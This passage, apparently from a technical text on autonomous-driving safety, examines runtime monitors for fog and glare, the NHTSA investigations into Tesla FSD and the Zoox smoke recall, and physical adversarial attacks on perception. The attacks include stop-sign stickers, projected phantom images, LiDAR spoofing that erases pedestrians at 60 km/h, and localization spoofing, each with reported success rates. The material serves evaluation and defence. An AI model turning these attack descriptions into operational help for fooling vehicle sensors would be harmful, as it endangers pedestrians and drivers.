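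The monitor is useful because the miss rate falls from 7.6% to 2.7% on the inputs it accepts. But the detector found 71% of the pedestrians in the flagged inputs, and even a perfect fog monitor would not catch the 160 misses in clear air. Some of those misses involve small details, such as a person in dark clothes beside a dark van, that barely affect a score for the whole image.

Keser and colleagues tested the link between unusual inputs and errors on the Indian Driving Dataset. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ranked the Indian images by density under the Grounding DINO monitor, and kept only the most familiar images. The table gives the networks' mIoU on those images.

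| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The score does help predict errors, because all three networks improve at every step. But rejecting three quarters of the images raised mIoU by only 4 to 6 points, and a car could hardly drive if it rejected that many.

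At the threshold used in the earlier tests, the same monitor with the same flow flagged essentially every Indian image as unusual. A car built for German roads could use this to detect that it was in the wrong country, but not to identify which Indian streets were dangerous. For a release decision, the miss rate on accepted inputs and the share of driving that the monitor accepts are therefore more useful than AUROC, which measures neither.

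### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal frames, it produces 360 false alarms an hour. At the threshold used in the foundation-model tests, which rejects 5% of normal images, it would produce 1,800.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only when the score stays high for five frames in a row, or half a second. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would produce five in a row with probability 0.01⁵, or about once in 280,000 hours. That reduction would justify the delay, during which a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m.

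But successive frames are alike, so false alarms tend to persist. Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 flagged frames then form about 36 runs averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 66% last at least five frames, so requiring five flagged frames in a row still leaves about 24 false alarms an hour. To get below one an hour, the system would have to wait 3.6 seconds, during which the car travels 108 m.

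Waiting for several frames in a row can also delay true alarms by more than half a second. If the monitor catches each foggy frame with probability 0.6, independently, it needs about 30 frames on average before it catches five in a row. That is three seconds, or 89 m. (If the frames are alike, the monitor may catch one fog bank at once and miss the next for much longer.)

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms without adding a delay, but the monitor then misses more shifted frames. The table shows how many shifted frames it catches if the scores of normal and shifted frames both follow bell curves of equal width.

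| AUROC | Shifted frames caught with 360 false alarms an hour | Shifted frames caught with 3.6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3% | 0.07% |
| 0.89 | 28% | 2% |
| 0.97 | 63% | 14% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch only one shifted frame in seven at a false-alarm rate that a driver might tolerate. Real scores don't exactly follow the curves behind this estimate, so a developer has to measure the trade-off between detections and false alarms on whole drives, at the threshold the car will use.

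False alarms are a bigger problem when the condition is rare. If dense fog covers 0.5% of driving and the monitor flags 63% of foggy frames and 1% of normal ones, 76% of the frames it flags are normal. A driver who sees mostly false warnings may learn to ignore the true ones.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The best-documented dispute about a monitor on public roads concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

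Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor that warns the driver. Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023.

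By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, still with one death. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improved version might have affected three of the nine if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and its conclusion implies that it did not expect the update to have changed the other six.

NHTSA makes stronger claims about specific crashes than about the system in general. It states that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. It adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and that in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA writes only that the available data "raise concerns" about the system in general. The claim that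 the monitor has a safety defect remains an allegation, and NHTSA's later letter to Tesla still calls it the "alleged defect". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* went further by reporting that the agency "found" that the system fails to warn drivers.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the Tesla case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall. The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek. NHTSA will assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026, opening summary).

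Tesla has said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA wrote in March that it didn't know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it. If the technique uses the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but not detail lost where the sun saturates the sensor.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. In several of them, NHTSA asks for the quantities that determine whether a monitor works.

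| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Times from when a condition comes into view to recognition, alert and disengagement | Whether the driver gets enough warning |
| Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | How much of its range the system loses |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether the data contain the conditions of the crashes |
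| True and false alarms, missed conditions and the threshold | How Tesla balanced misses against false alarms |
| Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with their trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms meant more misses |
| Reasons for changing an alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | Whether Tesla tested how well drivers notice the new alert |

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

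Even full answers to NHTSA's questions might not give a crash rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA requested FSD's monthly mileage but not how much of it was in poor visibility. NHTSA also wrote in March that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The nine known cases may therefore not be all of them, and nobody can yet compare them with the number of times FSD drove safely in such conditions. The inquiry also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and it gives general rain and darkness as examples of what wipers and headlights may clear. It therefore largely leaves out ordinary night driving, where the camera detectors discussed earlier lost the most performance.

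### Smoke that a driverless fleet met in service

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software of 105 driverless vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into heavy smoke. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the empty vehicle came to an active fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had marked it off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed, and firefighters blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox identified no injuries. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas.

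Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. Unlike the claim about Tesla, this is the manufacturer's own finding. But the form's space for the cause is blank, so the form doesn't show which part of the system failed. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle reacted to something, though too late to stay out. Zoox also wrote that the new software enhances an existing ability to detect smoke, which implies that the old version had some protection that was inadequate.

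When the company first reported the recall to NHTSA on 8 July, it had already strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. It released the new software to the fleet on 15 July. In practice, these measures narrow the operational design domain, and they work only if someone sends the fleet the locations of the fires. The recall report includes no test results for the new software.

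After reviewing its records, Zoox concluded that this was the only event of its kind. The report doesn't give the number of times the vehicles met heavy smoke, so we can't tell whether the old software usually handled it well. The vehicles may have met it only once and failed. If they had met it 300 times and failed once, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.6%. Zoox could narrow the range of possible failure rates by searching the fleet's recordings for smoke that its vehicles passed without incident.

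## How engineered inputs exploit the gap

Engineered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples, are objects, markings or signals that someone designs to make the perception system err. A few stickers on a stop sign don't change its correct label, but they move the image into a region that the training and validation data hardly cover. Fog does this too, but an attacker chooses the stickers for the errors they cause in the detector.

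### Covariate shift or a separate problem

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats these inputs as covariate shift, because they expose the deployed model to images that the training distribution lacks. In terms of the earlier formula for the change in risk, the attacker moves probability to inputs where the expected loss r(x) is close to 1.

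*Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that the usual remedies for covariate shift don't help against engineered inputs. Importance weighting fails because the validation set has no altered signs to weight. Collecting altered signs and training on them doesn't help either, because an attacker can design new alterations for the new model. Fog, by contrast, doesn't change when a developer trains on foggy images. *Random Spiking* also accepts that attackers can adapt, and concludes that the defender always lags behind them.

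The two views are compatible. The term "covariate shift" correctly describes what changes, but the deployment distribution now depends on the model, so measuring risk under any fixed distribution is not enough.

Some engineered inputs fall outside the definition of covariate shift. If an attacker's laser erases every LiDAR point on a pedestrian, the scan may be identical to a scan of an empty road. The same input now has a different correct label, as in dense fog, and no amount of training on LiDAR scans can teach a model to detect the pedestrian.

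### Average and worst-case risk

Worst-case risk is the expected loss when an attacker may apply the most harmful change from a set Δ of allowed changes:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 ordinary stop signs, and some allowed pattern of stickers would make it miss 300, including those 20. The average risk is 2% and the worst-case risk is 30%. The worst-case figure can't be interpreted without a description of Δ, because allowing larger stickers can only raise it.

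The formula lets the attacker choose a new change for every image, which overstates what one printed sticker can do. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles v, and

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell_v(\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell_v(\delta)\Big]$$

A digital attack that alters each frame separately therefore gives a higher error rate than the same attacker could achieve with a fixed object.

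*Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) points out that the worst-case approach needs no ratio of probabilities and still applies to inputs outside the support of the training distribution. The approach can also describe natural shifts. In the earlier fog example, if the share of pedestrians in fog can range from 1% to 20%, the worst-case miss rate is 7.6%.

### Why sampled data do not contain these inputs

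Suppose a linear classifier detects stop signs in grey images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, and a positive total means "stop sign". One sign scores 0.5. Someone then changes every pixel by 0.01, which is about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels and hard for a person to notice.

If each change has the opposite sign to its pixel's weight, every pixel lowers the score by 0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

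$$\text{aligned: }10{,}000\times0.01\times0.01=1.0\qquad\text{random: }\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.01\times0.01=0.01$$

The aligned change takes the score from 0.5 to −0.5, so the classifier no longer detects the sign. A random change usually leaves the score between 0.48 and 0.52. To hide the sign, it would have to shift the score 50 times as far as it typically does, which has a probability below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. A validation set could contain every image a fleet ever records, with all their sensor noise, and still not include such a change.

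Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on neural networks that classify handwritten digits. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 in the harmful direction, one network misclassified 89.4% of the digits. The changes were visible but left the digits readable. They then trained two networks on digits with random changes of the same size. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the deliberately altered digits, so training on random noise gave them almost no protection against changes in the harmful direction.

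Researchers dispute whether deep networks fail because they are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the harmful direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind this explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable and describes a rival explanation, in which networks rely on features that help predict the label but are easy to disturb. The example's lesson about sampling holds under either explanation, because random changes rarely point in one particular direction among thousands.

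*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes another view, that these inputs follow from a network's limited resistance to random noise. The linear example fits this view as well. Random changes of 0.5 per pixel, half the brightness range, would typically move the score by 0.5 and hide the sign about 16% of the time. From this error rate under heavy noise, we can infer that an aligned change of just over 0.005 per pixel would be enough to hide the sign.

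### Signs, patches, light and false returns

Attackers can change the scene, the light that reaches the sensor, or the sensor itself. They can change the scene by altering signs and road markings. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. Attackers can also put printed patches on other vehicles or roadside objects. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, which forms a recognisable picture only from a certain viewpoint.

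Whole objects can have the same effect. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) studies camouflage patterns meant to fool detectors that combine images from several cameras. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can redirect LiDAR beams so that objects appear or disappear. In simulation, the mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and led to hazardous driving.

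Some attacks leave no mark on the scene. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study of projected "phantom" images that appear for a split second and a 2024 study of reflected infrared laser light, which people can't see. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated sound waves that shake the camera and blur the image, and electromagnetic interference that distorts the image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that an attacker puts on the camera lens, leaving the road sign untouched.

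If a false pulse reaches a LiDAR at the right moment, the sensor treats it as an echo and records a point where there is no object. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) distinguishes this attack, called spoofing, from blinding, in which strong light swamps the receiver. Natural noise, such as echoes from fog, also adds and removes points, but not in patterns chosen to form a wall or hide a pedestrian.

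### Attacks on the sign recognition of commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They used four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognises both stop signs and 25 mph signs, one recognises only stop signs, and two recognise only 25 mph signs, which gave the team five functions to test. They tested each function against three published methods for hiding signs, and applied each method using two publicly available models, for a total of 30 combinations.

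The researchers put the signs up on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and drove each car towards them from about 50 m away at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests used whole production cars but covered only the display, not any automatic braking.

| Measurement of hiding attacks | Average success |
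|---|---|
| Original papers, on academic models the attacker had not used | 51.6% |
| Repeat by Wang, Xie and colleagues on six academic models, per frame | 39.1% |
| The same repeat, estimated per approach to the sign | 12.6% |
| Four commercial cars, per approach | 6.67% |

The last figure represents 2 of the 30 combinations. Both successes involved the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked on all three runs. Success on academic models poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, succeeded in one.

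The cars' memory may explain part of the difference between academic and commercial results. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work in every period long enough for the car to recognise the sign. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability f_j in period j, and the periods are independent, then

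$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five periods and f = 0.5 in each, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. Memory therefore makes it harder to hide real signs but easier to create false ones. On unfamiliar academic models, one published method had an estimated success rate per approach of 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating them. The team did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

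Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed has it.

The low commercial rate is also limited evidence that the cars resist these attacks. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results because none of the combinations gave mixed results, but all three runs used the same sign in similar light. The low speed also favoured the cars. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 m and needs one second to do so, and an attack works in 90% of one-second intervals. By the formula above, the attack would hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

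### How the early sign experiments differed

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe one of the three methods in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it at 15 combinations of distance (1.5 to 12 m) and angle (0° to 60°). Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a phone in a car that approached from about 76 m at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

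Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on a classifier they had trained themselves, not on a vehicle's perception system. They designed the stickers with full access to the classifier and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the attack's success rate fell to 70%. A car has to find the sign before it can classify it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported that ordinary detectors still recognised such signs.

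*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later claimed consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. The tests on four cars suggest that such a result can be real but provide little evidence about other vehicles.

### False LiDAR returns at road speed

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) reports the most realistic LiDAR tests in this literature. Earlier experiments had used vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less and attack distances of at most 15 m. In the new tests, a car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a roadside spoofing device on a private road at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 m outside the lane, and the team tried to remove the pedestrian from the scan. They made four runs at each speed.

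The tests covered two recent LiDARs, one of which marks its pulses so it can reject light from other sources. In the table, the miss rate without an attack is 100% minus the detection rate, and the miss rate under attack is the reported attack success rate at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary LiDAR: no attack | Ordinary LiDAR: attack | Marked pulses: no attack | Marked pulses: attack |
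|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

Against marked pulses, the attack's 50% "success" at 20–30 m shows no effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often in the columns without an attack. The lack of effect at this range gives the car little protection, however. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 40 m to stop from 60 km/h, and beyond 40 m the attack hid the pedestrian from both LiDARs every time.

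A person drove the car in those tests. Sato and colleagues also attacked a small automated vehicle that ran Autoware with an older LiDAR. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car, although without the attack it stopped 7 m short. At 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. They think the same outcomes are very likely at higher speeds. The 60 km/h results make this plausible for similar vehicles, but they did not attack a commercial robotaxi, or any automated vehicle at that speed.

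False returns can also mislead a car about its own position. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical lane, in three common localization methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier attempts had often failed because of the many distinctive surfaces.

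### From a wrong detection to a crash

A high error rate in one component does not always change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection but had no effect on the full system, because tracking, planning and control compensated. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, removing an object from LiDAR data leads to a collision only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion and the attack continues almost without interruption while the car is close to a moving object.

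Several studies from 2026 test how attacks affect later stages of the driving system, mostly without a full-sized vehicle. *Off the Rails* (2026) added patches to recorded drives and tested networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In the detailed results for a single drive, its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, while its rates of leaving the road and driving the wrong way stayed at zero. Sahu and colleagues let two driving systems respond to their attacks in the CARLA simulator, where driving scores fell by 99% in the worst case, though this was not typical. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a real camera and a small, moving model car.

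A simulated image also bypasses the real lens, sensor and processor, any of which may weaken an engineered pattern. These results justify testing a vehicle, but they don't measure how often it would fail.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training image, then trains the model on the altered image with its correct label. Even the fastest search roughly doubles the computation. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, adversarial training cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model's average confidence on the remaining errors was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would miss many of them.

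Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, and this protection can weaken under covariate shift. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered standard image collections without changing what the pictures meant, and found that the robustness of adversarially trained models could change drastically. A developer who has made a sign detector robust by day therefore has to test its robustness again at night. The paper also cites evidence that making a model robust sometimes reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, although that accuracy improved slightly in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment.

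A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output. For a linear classifier with score w·x, the proof is simple. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), an adversarial change has to be at least as large as the distance to the decision boundary:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\ge\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

In the earlier example, w has length 1 and the score is 0.5, so the total change must have a length of at least 0.5. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that is 0.005 per pixel. Proving such a limit for a deep network requires tracking the possible changes through every layer, which takes far more computation and usually gives a looser limit.

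The certificate also covers only faint changes to the pixels, so it doesn't guarantee correct output when a sticker or fog changes the image more strongly. A sticker that covers a tenth of the pixels and changes each by 0.5 can move the score by 5, ten times the margin.

Checks over time compare successive frames, which delays the response to real changes. They fail if the attack lasts longer than the check, or if one false detection is enough, as when the system remembers signs it has detected. Sahu and colleagues proposed a network that checks for inconsistencies across the image and over time, and tested it in simulation.

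Checking sensors against each other again raises the question of what a car should do when they disagree. A car that acts on a detection from either sensor will stop for a fake wall in the LiDAR scan, while one that waits for both to agree can miss a pedestrian whom an attacker has erased from the scan. Sato and colleagues think current sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence, partly because highly automated vehicles rely so heavily on LiDAR. Extra sensors also cost money and give attackers more targets.

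LiDAR makers can make false pulses harder to insert by randomizing pulse timing or marking pulses, two features they introduced to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. Random timing defeats attacks that depend on predicting the scan. Marking weakened an older removal attack, but the results above show that a stronger attack can overcome it. More complex marks need more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict, or leave less power for measuring distance.

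A car can use a stored map to find a stop sign that stickers hide from its camera. The map can't help with pedestrians or temporary signs, needs constant updating, and is useful only if the car knows its own position. An attack that shifts the estimated position by 4 m can make the car look up the wrong lane. Nagata and colleagues check the LiDAR position against motion sensors inside the car, which laser light can't affect, and report that this detects the attack and reduces the error. But position estimates from motion sensors drift, so they can replace the LiDAR only briefly. Wang, Xie and colleagues examined 13 car brands with sign recognition and found no evidence that 12 of them combine the camera with a map or another source.

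Runtime monitors may help too, since Sato and colleagues expect the scattered points left by a removal attack to be easy to recognise. The car could then slow down, which would make it much less likely to kill anyone, although an attacker who only wants to block traffic would still succeed.

### Reporting worst-case results beside average ones

An evaluator should report the two risks separately. Combining them would require knowing how often attacks occur, which can change quickly once an attack is known to work. If one stop sign in 10 million carries effective stickers, the average miss rate barely changes, even if every car misses that sign.

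A failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe. If a search finds changes that hide 30% of signs, the worst-case risk over the allowed changes is at least 30%, and a better search might find more. If a certificate proves that 45% of the signs are safe from these changes, the worst-case risk is at most 55%. Without such a proof, the evaluator should report the risk as "at least 30%" and state how hard the team searched.

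The next table shows what a useful report might contain, with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Average risk | Misses 2% of stop signs on the intended routes |
| Allowed changes | Stickers on up to 10% of the sign |
| Attacker's knowledge | Public models only, no access to the car's software |
| Conditions | Daylight, 5–50 m, up to 30° to the side, 50 km/h |
| What the team tested | Whole production car, one result per approach |
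| Result without stickers | 3 misses in 300 approaches (1%) |
| Result with stickers | 45 misses in 300 approaches (15%) |
| Proven upper limit | None |

The results without stickers have to be measured at the same distances, speeds and light levels as the results with them, or the evaluator could mistake ordinary misses for the effect of the attack. If the search produced several sticker designs, the report should give the result for each, because an attacker would use the most effective one and an average would understate its effect.

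A good worst-case score also can't replace separate scores for fog, night and new cities. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* explains that robustness to an attack limits the loss from every change the attack is allowed to make, provided the attack finds the worst one. Natural shifts often fall outside those allowed changes. A detector with guaranteed resistance to small pixel changes may still miss a pedestrian in fog, because fog changes most pixels by much more than the guarantee covers.
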